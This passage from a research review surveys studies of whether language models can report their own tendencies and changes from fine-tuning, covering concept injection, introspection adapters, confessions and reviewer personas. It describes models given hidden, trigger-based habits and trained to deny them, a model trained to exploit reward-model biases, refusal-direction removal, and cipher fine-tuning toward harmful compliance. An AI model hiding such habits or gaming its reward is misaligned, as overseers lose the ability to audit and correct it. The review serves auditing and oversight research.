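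Hardt shows that two successive updates reveal the feedback strength. For Llama, this would mean measuring its gaps before training, after one round and after two. If the gaps rose by 0.20 and then by 0.10, the ratio would be one half, and they should rise another 0.10 in total before settling. This works only if the ratio stays the same from round to round, which a third round would test. One more round of training in Blandfort and Pawar's experiment would have given a first estimate for all four models.

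### Better at single answers, no better at tendencies

The researchers also repeated the self-prediction training that Binder's group had used, with 30,000 examples in which a model predicts a property of its next answer. They wanted to know whether a model that learns to predict single answers also learns how it tends to behave. The table gives scores before and after this training. The last two columns show average correlations between forecasts and measured rates.

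| Model | Single answers predicted correctly | Tendencies, from a description | Tendencies, with test items shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.40 → 0.33 |

Always guessing the most common answer would have scored between 38% and 43% in the first column, so the models had learned a real skill. But the training barely changed their knowledge of their tendencies. A developer who checked only single answers would have seen Llama's self-knowledge improve greatly and missed that it still described its tendencies poorly.

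Training on rates also had narrow benefits. It improved forecasts for new categories of the same kind of question, but brought no consistent gain when models saw the exact items of other evaluations. Gemma was the exception, rising from 0.20 to 0.48, but most of that gain came from a single evaluation of misuse under pressure. Blandfort and Pawar call this pattern grain-locking, meaning that training at one level of generality improves self-knowledge only at that level. They didn't test whether training on rates helps a model predict single answers, so the evidence for grain-locking is weaker in that direction.

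A skill can spread further within a level. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict the effects of prompt edits, and the models also improved on transcripts from an automated tool that probes models for bad behaviour, a source absent from their training. The questions still concerned one conversation at a time.

### Why a tendency may be harder to report

Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation, which they label as interpretation. When a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about the answer it is about to give, so training only has to connect that information to the model's self-report. But a tendency is a fact about many prompts, and it may not be contained in any single computation. In that case, training can only add a stored association between a type of question and a number, such as 83 for questions about power.

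If that is right, stored numbers should become outdated after an update, as memorised facts would, while reports about single answers could still match the model's new behaviour. Qwen's forecasts look like stored numbers because they fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Llama's forecasts do not, unless its behaviour moved towards them.

Earlier experiments are also evidence against a strict version of this account. Plunkett's models could report the preferences behind many of their choices, and Wang's group found that training on risky choices adds nearly the same pattern to a model's activations whatever text it is processing. A tendency produced this way would be present in every computation, and a model could in principle report it. An irregular tendency spread over unrelated situations might have no such pattern.

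Blandfort and Pawar propose several tests:

- **Ask for the rate in two ways.** Show the model all the items in a condition and ask for one overall rate, then ask about each item separately and average the replies. If combining information is the difficulty, the overall rate should be less accurate.
- **Make the model answer before it predicts.** If writing out its answer to an item improves the forecast, the model can simulate itself but doesn't do so unprompted.
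- **Test each kind of training on the other task.** Models trained on rates should gain almost nothing on single answers, and the reverse.
- **Look inside an open model.** A probe could try to read the model's rates from its activations as it answers. Success would suggest that the information is there but doesn't reach the model's words.

As a further test, researchers could train a model on a record of its rates, fine-tune it on something unrelated that shifts those rates, and ask for forecasts again without giving it a new record. If the model had only stored the numbers, its forecasts would still match the old rates.

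## Noticing planted activations at successive stages of training

Blandfort and Pawar had to measure a model's behaviour before they could tell whether its forecasts were right. Researchers can instead set the right answer in advance by planting a pattern in a model's activations and asking whether it notices anything. Two teams have done this with saved checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and so could see when the ability appeared. The model learned to distinguish trials with a planted concept from trials without one during preference training that wasn't designed to teach this. But even the pretrained model could often locate a disturbance.

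### How concept injection works

To find the pattern for "bread", researchers record a model's activations at one layer as it reads "Tell me about bread". They subtract the average activations for many other words, which leaves a list of numbers, v, that stands for bread. They then add this pattern while the model answers a question about itself:

h(new) = h + αv

Here h is the model's activations at the chosen layer and α is the injection strength. A weak injection may have no effect, while a very strong one makes the model ramble about bread or write nonsense. The prompt says that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so in half of the trials.

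The hit rate is the share of trials with an injection in which the model reports one, and the false alarm rate is the share of trials without an injection in which it does. A model that reports an injection 40% of the time, whether or not there is one, has a hit rate of 40% without detecting anything, so researchers often subtract the false alarm rate from the hit rate. A stricter score counts only the trials in which the model also names the injected concept.

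### Claude notices about one injection in five

Lindsey (2026) introduced this test at Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the injected concept, so it couldn't work out the answer by reading its own reply. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20% of trials. The production versions of Claude gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

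Most trials failed. After one injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. It also depended on the prompt. When the researcher asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept.

Training after pretraining made a large difference. Claude models with pretraining alone gave many false alarms, and none did better than chance. Lindsey also tested variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests. Some older models did better as these variants than as production models, while other variants gave many false alarms. Each variant shared its pretraining with a production model, so later training must have caused the difference between them, but these comparisons don't show which part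 of that training was responsible.

### The stage that brings the ability in

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested OLMo-3.1-32B after each stage of its training: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. After pretraining, it often reported a planted activation when there was none. Google's Gemma3-27B, also tested after pretraining, reported one in 42.3% of trials without a planted activation and about 40% of trials with one.

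Supervised fine-tuning didn't help. OLMo's false alarm rate stayed high, and its hit rate was 11.5 percentage points below its false alarm rate. The hit rate can be the lower of the two because the researchers counted incoherent replies as a no, and injections can make replies incoherent. After preference training, false alarms fell to about zero and the hit rate was about 10%, a difference of 9.8 points. The researchers identify preference training as the stage that produces the ability. They show the rates after reinforcement learning only on a chart.

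They then ran that stage themselves. OLMo's developers had used a form of preference training called direct preference optimisation (DPO):

loss = −log σ(β × [change in log P(preferred) − change in log P(rejected)])

Each change is measured from a frozen copy of the starting model, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. With a larger β, the loss levels off sooner, so training tends to keep the model closer to where it started.

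Macar and colleagues trained adapters on 5,000 pairs from OLMo's public preference data. The table gives the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, in percentage points.

| Model | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | −11.5 (after supervised fine-tuning) | −2.7 (after pretraining) |
| DPO, β = 0.005 | Not reported | +4.6 |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | +5.8 | +3.2 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | +14.4 | −4.9 |
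| DPO, β = 0.5 | −0.3 | Not reported |
| Developer's own version | +9.8 (after preference training) | +38.2 (finished model) |

Short preference training produced the ability to notice planted activations in OLMo, but only at some settings. In Gemma, the best run reached about an eighth of the finished model's score, so something else in Google's training must also contribute.

The contrast between good and bad answers seems essential. The difference was −13.5 points when the researchers trained OLMo only on the preferred answers, and +0.6 when they randomly swapped which answer counted as preferred. With a different training method that kept the contrast, it was +14.3. The subject of the training data hardly mattered, since leaving out any one of eight kinds, such as code or safety, still gave between +8.3 and +14.2.

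Preference training mostly helped OLMo say no when no concept had been injected. It did much less to help the model name a concept that had been. OLMo noticed and named the concept in 1.7% of trials after supervised fine-tuning and 3.5% after preference training. The run that used only preferred answers reached 4.6%, even though that model couldn't tell injections from ordinary trials.

### Finding a disturbance before reporting one

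A model may give fewer false alarms because it detects injections better or because it now needs stronger evidence to answer yes. Suppose an internal signal averages 0 on ordinary trials and 1 on trials with an injection, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the model answers yes whenever the signal exceeds 0.5, it detects 69% of injections and gives false alarms on 31% of ordinary trials, a difference of 38 points. Raising the threshold to 2 lowers these rates to 16% and 2% and the difference to 14 points, even though the signal is just as informative.

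Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, found a change in reluctance in the same OLMo model. They randomly disturbed the activations for one sentence, by setting some to zero or adding noise, rather than injecting concepts. The pretrained model could already tell which of two sentences they had disturbed, but it answered at chance when they showed it a single sentence and asked whether they had disturbed it.

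After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo said yes more often as the disturbance grew stronger. Preference training then made it say yes less often, both about disturbances and to questions it couldn't answer, such as whether an unseen coin had landed on heads. Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that preference training raised the model's threshold for saying yes without making it less sensitive to disturbances.

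Greater reluctance to report an injection can't alone explain the results for concept injection. Pretrained Gemma had a false alarm rate of 42%, and its hit rate was no higher, though it could have been. Greater reluctance would have lowered both rates together, so later training must also have linked some internal sign of the injection to the answer. Macar and colleagues found such a link in the finished Gemma, where certain features push the model towards "no" and an injection weakens them. This pattern was much weaker in the pretrained model.

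The two teams' results still differ for the supervised fine-tuning stage, after which OLMo could report noise but not concepts. The teams used different disturbances and asked different questions, and Macar's team let the model write a reply while Fornasiere's offered fixed options. Any of these could explain the discrepancy.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, traced the internal sign of an injected activation pattern back to early pretraining. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, injected a pattern into one, and asked the model which one they had altered. They also trained a probe to identify the altered sentence from the model's activations at the point where it would answer.

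| Checkpoint | Probe finds the sentence | Model names the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion fragments of text | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released pretrained model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Information about an injection's location was present long before the model could report it. Even before training, with random weights, the probe found the sentence containing the injection 37.2% of the time. Rubin and colleagues therefore warn that locating an injection may require only an easily read trace, not a general ability to inspect one's own processing. The injections were also four times the usual size of the activations. Moving the injection from the first layer to the seventh reduced the pretrained model's accuracy from 89.6% to 37.7%.

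### A habit of denial

Training that teaches a model to report injections can also teach it to deny them. Developers often train assistants to say that they have no thoughts or feelings, and a question about an "injected thought" may trigger that denial. Macar and colleagues tested this by weakening Gemma's tendency to refuse. They found the direction, r, that separates its activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones, then removed part of the activations along it:

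h(new) = h − w × (h·r / r·r) × r

The number w sets how much to remove. The table shows the results at injection strength 2.

| Gemma3-27B | Noticed the injection | Noticed and named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| After refusal removal | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The model's hit rate rose far more than its false alarm rate, so it hadn't simply started saying yes to everything. Its training seems to have been hiding an ability it already had, much as some fine-tuned models still recognised unanswerable questions but no longer said so. The main change was in how readily it reported planted activations. Its accuracy in naming the concept didn't improve, at 43% of the cases it noticed before the removal and 38% afterwards.

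The effect was smaller in other models. Four more improved, but OLMo improved least, by 14.6 points at the best layer and strength and by almost nothing on average at strength 2. Removing a random direction had little effect.

The researchers also trained five finished models to prefer answers that affirmed having something like internal states over answers that denied it. The best version of this training improved detection of planted activations at strength 2 in every model. When the training rewarded emotional language instead, it mostly increased false alarms. These models may not have anything like feelings, so developers who used this method would be training models to make a doubtful claim in order to improve their reports of planted activations, which developers can check.

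In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a similar hidden signal without changing the model. They injected a concept into the first part of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, stopped, then asked the model about it. The probability of a "yes" answer was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt explained how a model might be able to introspect, those figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%.

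The researchers also converted activations from intermediate layers into word probabilities, as if each layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% near layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the final layers. They don't know whether later training caused this fall. The prompt's effect also varied between models. The same prompt lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

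Further training might hide an ability that editing a model had uncovered. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five models to remove refusals, then trained the models further. Supervised fine-tuning undid 69% of the effect on average, while reinforcement learning from human feedback undid only 2%. The edit was still almost intact in the weights, so a developer who checked only the weights would have missed the change in behavior. They measured refusals, not the detection of injections, but an ability that appears only when refusals are weak could disappear when they return.

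### Teaching a small model to notice

Developers can also train the skill directly. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) first showed that yes-or-no questions can't be trusted in small models. Injections pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards "yes" just as strongly when it was asked whether the Moon was made of green cheese as when it was asked about the injection. The researchers therefore asked models which of ten sentences contained the injection, so that a general tendency to say yes wouldn't help.

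Training adapters on examples in which the correct reply was the number of the altered sentence raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%, averaged over layers and strengths. The injection layer varied during this training; with a fixed layer, accuracy reached only 28.2%. Larger models gained less, with Llama-3.1-8B rising from 16.8% to 28.3%.

Hahami and colleagues also report that the skill carried over to judging which of two sentences had the stronger injection, but the evidence is weak. Average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing would give 50%, and the result came from a different version of the training.

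They measured the skill after each pass through the training examples and published the best result, but they never trained the models on anything else afterwards to see whether the skill lasts. A 1B model that has just learned to locate injections might lose the skill as quickly as Binder's models lost self-prediction.

Training for detection can have side effects too. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models that detected up to 95.5% of injections of unfamiliar concepts, with no false alarms. Detecting injections didn't help these models resist them, and they were easier to steer this way than before training. They also complied with more harmful requests.

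### What does the model notice?

Lederman and Mahowald further tested their view that models detect an injection without access to its content. They set the model's first reply to "Bread." before asking it about an injection of the concept "bread". In Qwen3-235B, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 points and detection by up to 11.4. Naming the concept therefore seems to depend on a different process from detection, such as the injection making the word more likely as the model writes.

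Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer some evidence that content survives. Their model picked "programming" from a shuffled list almost every time they had injected it, though it never picked "cats" or "bread" when those were the right answers. But they accept Lederman and Mahowald's point that this result might show only that the injected pattern persists, not that the model recognises it as an injection.

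Even detection is less specific than it looks. At many layers, Qwen3-235B was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. At a layer where it did distinguish the two, injections still led it 29% of the time to claim that it felt it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald think the detection effect is real at such layers.

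Singh and colleagues argue that a correct report may not show that a model recognized an injection. In the standard test, every trial with an injection is also unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting anything strange. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the standard test, often reported injections in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, neither model could reliably distinguish injections from manipulated prompts.

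This objection is compatible with the circuit that Macar's team found. The team showed that detection doesn't come from a single direction that makes the model say yes, and it describes the mechanism as anomaly detection, which alone doesn't meet Singh and colleagues' stricter definition of introspection. The dispute matters to developers because they can't tell from a general anomaly signal whether the cause was an injection, a strange prompt or something else.

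### From planted changes to trained ones

Noticing an injected activation is different from noticing a weight update. An injection changes the activations but not the weights, so the rest of the network processes activations as before, and the change can stand out. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the new activations become the ones the model normally produces. The updated model may have nothing that marks them as unusual, and it has no copy of the earlier checkpoint to compare them with.

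Some updates may be more like an injection. For example, the training on risky choices that Wang's group studied adds a nearly constant pattern to a model's activations. If that pattern were strong enough, a model might detect it as it detects a planted concept. None of these injection studies tested this by fine-tuning a habit into a model and asking whether it noticed the change.

One of Pearson-Vogel's prompts falsely told Qwen that researchers might have fine-tuned its weights to favour a concept, when they had injected the concept into its activations. With the text about introspection added, the model distinguished trials with and without an injection 84% of the time, compared with 70% when the prompt described the method correctly. Because it reported fine-tuning that had never happened, a developer couldn't conclude from such a model's yes that its weights had changed.

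## Separate adapters that report what fine-tuning changed

A model that reports a change to its weights may be wrong, as Qwen was when it confirmed fine-tuning that had never happened. To get more reliable reports, researchers have fine-tuned many copies of one model, giving each a known habit, and then trained a single adapter that makes every copy describe its own habit. A developer attaches the adapter only to question the model.

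Such adapters can describe habits that were missing from their training, but they also report habits that a model doesn't have. Researchers have used them on models that had been through more than one stage of training. Nobody has yet followed one adapter through a series of updates.

### Why a separate module might last

When Binder's group taught GPT-4o to predict itself, the new skill shared its weights with everything else the model did, so later fine-tuning could overwrite it. A reporting adapter keeps the skill apart. Suppose W is a table of the original model's weights, Δ is the change that fine-tuning made, and BA is the reporting adapter. The model that answers questions about itself then computes with:

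W + Δ + BA

Another round of fine-tuning changes Δ but not B or A. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that the order of addition doesn't matter, so attaching the adapter to an updated model gives the same result as applying the update to a model that already has the adapter.

The adapter can still stop working, because B and A only transform the activations that reach them, and Δ changes those activations. An adapter trained only on small updates of one kind may give a wrong report when the update is larger or of a different kind.

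### A first version for hidden topics

Goel's group calls its method Diff Interpretation Tuning. In the main experiment, the researchers trained each of 4,760 copies of a small model to bring up a particular topic, such as Lady Gaga or the NBA, only when the prompt began with that copy's secret code. They then trained one adapter on 4,660 of the copies to answer "What topic were you trained on?" and tested it on the other 100. A second model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic.

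| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the copy, without the adapter | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Let another model guess from 20 ordinary answers | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| Let another model guess from 20 answers given with the secret code | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| Ask the copy, with the adapter | 4.76 | 4.82 |

With the adapter, a copy named its topic about as well as an outsider who already knew the code. Each Qwen3-4B copy in the training set cost about 1.6 cents of computing, and all 4,660 cost roughly $75.

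But the skill was narrow. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to summarise news stories that copies of the model had learned, and it scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B. When they swapped the two adapters, neither scored above 1.25 on the other's task. An adapter trained to report the secret codes got none of 100 right. The researchers suggest that finding the input that triggers a behaviour may be harder than naming the behaviour, but they call this partly speculation.

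### Hundreds of habits and one adapter

*Introspection Adapters*, released in April 2026, extends the method to larger models and far more varied habits. The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, and the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a habit and describe it in the first person, for example "I downplay fire risks to cause harm".
2. Instruct the original model to behave that way, collect its answers, and discard those that don't show the habit.
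3. Fine-tune a copy on the remaining answers without the instruction. The researchers made 682 copies in eight groups, including harmful and harmless roles, habits with triggers, and habits that appear only rarely.
4. Freeze each copy and attach the same adapter to all of them. Ask general questions about unusual behaviour, and train only the adapter to produce the description that belongs to each copy.
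5. Attach the adapter to a copy left out of the training and ask it the same kind of question.

The fourth step minimises the following loss, averaged over the copies i:

loss = −log P(description i | question, W + Δᵢ + BA)

The adapter BA is the same for every copy, but the right answer differs from copy to copy. General questions give few clues about which answer is right, so the adapter has to rely mainly on how each Δᵢ changes the activations.

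Larger models did much better on held-out habits of familiar kinds. The share of correct reports rose from 37.7% in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% in one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size. In a separate test of the 14-billion-weight model, training on seven groups of habits instead of one raised accuracy from 20.5% to 64.4%.

Neither kind of gain carried over fully to AuditBench, a set of 56 models given hidden habits and trained to deny them. There, the Qwen model's correct reports rose from 1.9% with one group to 10.0% with five and then levelled off. Llama's adapter was more useful. With it, an AI investigator allowed ten guesses per model found the hidden habit 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool.

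More training data could also make the reports less accurate. Training the adapter on additional models that played harmless roles cut Llama's average rate of correctly reporting misaligned habits on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suspect that so many examples of helpful behaviour made the adapter less likely to report harm.

An adapter of width 1, attached to a single layer of the 14-billion-weight model, still reached 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. The copies therefore seem to hold much of the information already, and the adapter mainly helps them report it. An adapter that stores little about any particular model might have less information that can go out of date, but the researchers didn't test this.

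### Reports of habits that do not exist

The adapter often reports a habit from its training data that the model it is applied to does not have. The problem is especially clear on the unmodified base model. To reduce it, *Introspection Adapters* added a round of direct preference optimisation using a tenth of the copies, held out from the earlier training. A second model scored the adapter's reports from 1 to 10. The researchers then paired reports scoring at least 7 with reports scoring at least 2 points lower, and true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated habits.

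Correct reports became more common after the training, with the largest gains on AuditBench and on harmful habits hidden among harmless ones. The researchers think the training suppressed reports of invented habits. However, they did not publish a comparison of false reports before and after the training on models without a planted habit, and they say they had no harmless fine-tuned Llama as a control.

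Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) provided such a control in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*. They tested a published introspection adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden habit and one without. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a hit if any of the five replies described the right behaviour.

The adapter's hit rate ranged from 100% for a model that slipped French phrases into English replies to zero for one that switched to French entirely. The two models with perfect scores may have been among the adapter's training examples, since the published training script includes them by default. Where the hit rate was zero, at least 99% of the adapter's replies confidently described some other habit.

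The control model had only learned to give more thorough answers. Without an adapter, it mentioned this in response to 55% of the questions. With the introspection adapter, that fell to 36%, and most of the wrong replies described invented quirks.

Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a new adapter for every fine-tuned model, using the data it was fine-tuned on. They find a direction in the activations that represents the new behaviour by comparing the fine-tuning prompts with neutral ones. They then train the adapter to move the model's activations in that direction while the model answers general questions about itself. A penalty keeps the model describing the behaviour in English, because otherwise it may start answering in French. This method averaged a hit rate of 66% over the eight models, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter. Invented habits made up 29% of its replies instead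 of 59%, although independent raters judged the improvement smaller.

### Changes that nobody planted

In all these experiments, researchers chose the habit that the model later had to report. A developer may be more worried about side effects, such as a customer-service model that refuses fewer dangerous requests after training on ordinary conversations. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to report such side effects.

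They downloaded 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Of these, 121 came from Qwen3-14B and 92 from Gemma3-12B. The researchers gave each model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, including cyberattacks, fraud and copyright infringement. A second model scored every response from 1, a refusal, to 5, full compliance. For each category, they calculated:

shift = average score of the fine-tuned model − average score of the original

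If a model's average for cyberattacks rises from 1.5 to 1.7, the shift is +0.2, which the researchers label "slightly riskier". They call shifts smaller than 0.08 in either direction "largely unchanged" and shifts of 0.6 or more "substantially" safer or riskier. The adapter must make the model state the right label when someone asks how its safety has changed. The correct answer describes how behaviour changed between two checkpoints, whereas most self-reports describe only one.

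The models had become riskier on average in many categories, but both families had become safer on copyright, and individual models varied widely. Some of these changes were intended. One model has "direct-refusal" in its name, which suggests that its developers were training it to refuse. The published scores combine intended and unintended changes, so they don't show how well the adapters detect the unintended ones.

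### Reading the change separately

Yoshida's group also redesigned the adapter. A layer with a standard introspection adapter produces:

output = W₀x + Δh + BAx

Here x is the layer's input, W₀x is what the original weights make of it, and Δh is what fine-tuning adds. The adapter term BAx depends only on x, so within that layer it has no direct access to Δh. The delta-aware adapter replaces the last two terms:

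output = W₀x + B[A₁ norm(W₀x); A₂ norm(Δh)]

"Norm" rescales each set of numbers to a standard size. A₁ and A₂ are thin matrices that compress the original output and the fine-tuning change separately, and B combines the results, so the adapter can respond to how the change relates to the original output. W₀x is not exactly what the original model would have produced, because x already reflects changes in earlier layers.

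The researchers trained on nine of the safety categories and held out the other four. They also held out some models, keeping all models from the same Hugging Face account on the same side of the split so that near-duplicates couldn't make the test easier. The table averages accuracy and macro-F1 over both model families. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

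| Method | New models, familiar categories | Familiar models, new categories | New models, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 24.8 | 26.1 | 25.6 |
| Always the most common training label | 39.5 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
| Fine-tuned model without an adapter | 12.9 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
| Probe on the activations | 48.5 | 54.1 | 36.8 |
| Standard adapter | 51.9 | 49.4 | 35.3 |
| Delta-aware adapter | 52.1 | 52.3 | 41.3 |

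The delta-aware adapter had the higher average in all three tests, but its lead in the first was only 0.2 points. The probe beat both adapters on familiar models. Models without an adapter scored below random guessing, partly because they had never learned to use the five label phrases and an answer counted only if it contained exactly one of them.

On new models and new categories, nearly all the benefit came from Qwen. The delta-aware adapter named the direction of change correctly 56.3% of the time for Qwen, compared with 48.4% for always giving the most common label. For Gemma, the figures were 51.9% and 51.0%, and with all five labels the adapter did slightly worse than always giving the most common one. The held-out test set contained only 12 Qwen models and 9 Gemma models, so a few unusual models could change these results.

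Separating the two inputs seemed to help for Qwen. When Yoshida and colleagues gave both branches the same input (the original output, the fine-tuning change, or their sum), five-label macro-F1 on new models and categories fell from 32.5 to about 18.

An adapter can also make a model write a full account of what changed, which a probe can't do. The researchers compared these accounts with reference reports based on the models' actual responses. The fine-tuned models wrote much better reports with either adapter than without one, and the delta-aware adapter had the higher combined score for coverage and precision in every test.

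### Confessions and a second persona

OpenAI's "confessions" method, introduced in December 2025, trains the reporting skill into the same weights the model uses for everything else. According to *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026), the model gives its main answer and then writes a separate confession. Training rewards the confession for honesty regardless of how well the answer did, so admitting misconduct does not lower the model's reward. Models trained this way rarely failed to report misbehaviour.

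Because one set of weights produces both the answer and the confession, honesty training could in principle make the answers worse. Later fine-tuning without confessions could also gradually weaken the model's ability to confess, but a developer who keeps confessions in the training data would give the model practice in reporting on its behaviour as that behaviour changes.

Dietz's group instead put a reporting persona in an adapter. The model answers normally with the adapter off. The developer then switches the adapter on and adds a special marker and an instruction to review the answer. The model writes a review ending in PASS or FAIL. The system deletes the review before the conversation continues, so it can't influence later answers.

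To create training examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tasks with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one likely to cause misconduct. If the task was to review an essay, the second set might tell the model not to upset the writer. The model being trained answered under one set. Claude, with access to the set used, then wrote the correct review in the first person.

The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the model that scored its answers, and to deny doing so. The biases were invented, such as a preference for answers that mention a country's population.

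| Reviewer | Bad answers caught | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Altered Llama, without the persona | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama, without the persona | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Altered Llama, with the persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The gap between the last two rows may overstate the altered model's privileged access, because ordinary Llama had no training as a reviewer. The written reviews are stronger evidence because they often named the invented biases. None of the persona's training examples contained those biases, so the information must have come from the altered model.

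The persona was much worse at catching invented statistics unless it had trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may make up a number without representing it as false, and an adapter can't report what the model's activations don't contain.

### Several updates in a row

*Introspection Adapters* comes closest to testing successive updates. The researchers first taught nine copies of Llama to read and write in ciphers, using 20,000 harmless examples each. They then trained the same copies further on 317 harmful requests and answers in cipher. The finished copies behaved normally in plain English.

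The adapter had never trained on anything similar. The researchers questioned each copy, had another model condense the replies into five guesses, and repeated that step five times. At least one guess identified the willingness to help with harmful requests in 57.8% of the attempts, and this happened at least once for seven of the nine copies. The cipher never appeared in the reports, although it was the subject of the first and much larger update. According to the researchers, this is because the ciphers' names appeared only in users' messages, which the copies had not learned to write. They questioned the copies only after the second update, so the test doesn't show whether that update made the first one harder to report.

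Accumulated changes may be harder to report than a single one. The same adapter had been trained to report one habit per copy of a model. With it, the Llama with invented biases reported 16 of its 52 known biases, up from 2 without it. The Llama never reported the aim behind them, which was to get high scores from the scoring model.

Kutsyk and Zieliński followed one model through a single training run that taught it to answer in French after a secret marker. They trained a separate reporting adapter at each of five checkpoints. At steps 10 and 100, the model had learned little of the habit, and the adapters' hit rate was at most 8%. From step 120, the model switched to French fairly reliably, and the hit rate was above 50%. Training a new adapter at each checkpoint could therefore track the change, but each adapter took up to 200 steps to train, while the run lasted 160. The researchers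 didn't test whether an adapter from one checkpoint worked on the next.

Yoshida's collection would allow such a test. Judging by their names, 11 of the Qwen models are checkpoints saved between steps 60 and 500 of one training run. The researchers treated them as separate models and published no results for them as a sequence.

### Full fine-tuning and a new base model

Only Goel and colleagues report a direct test of full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights. They trained their adapter on the smallest possible LoRA updates, of width 1, and it worked just as well on updates of width 64. After full fine-tuning, the adapter's score stayed at 4.58 on Gemma3-4B but fell to 2.75 on Qwen3-4B, where 43% of the answers got the lowest mark. An outsider who knew the secret codes could still guess the Qwen models' topics with a score of 4.53, so the models had learned the topics but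 the adapter often failed to report them accurately.

A less drastic change can have the same effect. When Kutsyk and Zieliński used different LoRA settings to teach Qwen3-14B to insert French phrases, the introspection adapter's hit rate fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. Developers often change such settings between updates, so they would need to retest an adapter even if it worked last time.

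The delta-aware adapter needs the fine-tuning change as a separate input, so a developer who has merged an update into the main weights can't use it directly. A developer who kept the original weights could subtract them from the new ones to recover the change, even after full fine-tuning. Yoshida's group tested only models whose changes were already separate.

No group moved a trained adapter to a different base model. They trained new adapters for each base, and an adapter's weight matrices may not fit a model with layers of a different size. *Introspection Adapters* tested base models that already had a hidden habit. The researchers fine-tuned new copies of two AuditBench models and trained an adapter to report only what they had added to the copies. The adapter revealed the original habit in 8% and 10% of replies, compared with 22% and 26% when the habit was added after the adapter was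 trained. Older changes may become harder to detect if a developer uses each new release as the base for a new adapter.

The training examples may remain useful for longer than the adapter. Dietz's group trained the persona for the altered Llama twice, once on answers from the ordinary model and once on answers from the altered one. Overall accuracy was 96.0% both times, though the two sets of examples covered different topics. The group trained the persona on the altered weights both times, so after an update a developer might be able to reuse the examples but would still have to repeat the training.

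## Checking and retraining self-knowledge over a run of updates

An adapter that reports a model's habits correctly may fail after the next update, as may any other kind of self-report. How often a developer needs to recheck self-reports depends on how often the weights change. Anthropic and OpenAI offer versions with fixed weights and release successors under new names. But Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its Composer model on users' responses and can replace it several times a day.

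### How models change while people use them

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind each model ID never change, and an updated version gets a new ID. A model's behaviour can still shift slightly when Anthropic changes the software around it, such as the safety classifiers or the code that picks each word.

OpenAI also offers fixed versions, called snapshots, which OpenAI's *chat latest* describes as a way to keep behaviour consistent. Customers can instead use the name chat-latest, which always points to the model that ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a new snapshot under that name on 24 June. OpenAI replaced it on 7 October and again on 24 November, when it recommended its GPT-6.2 models for production use rather than chat-latest.

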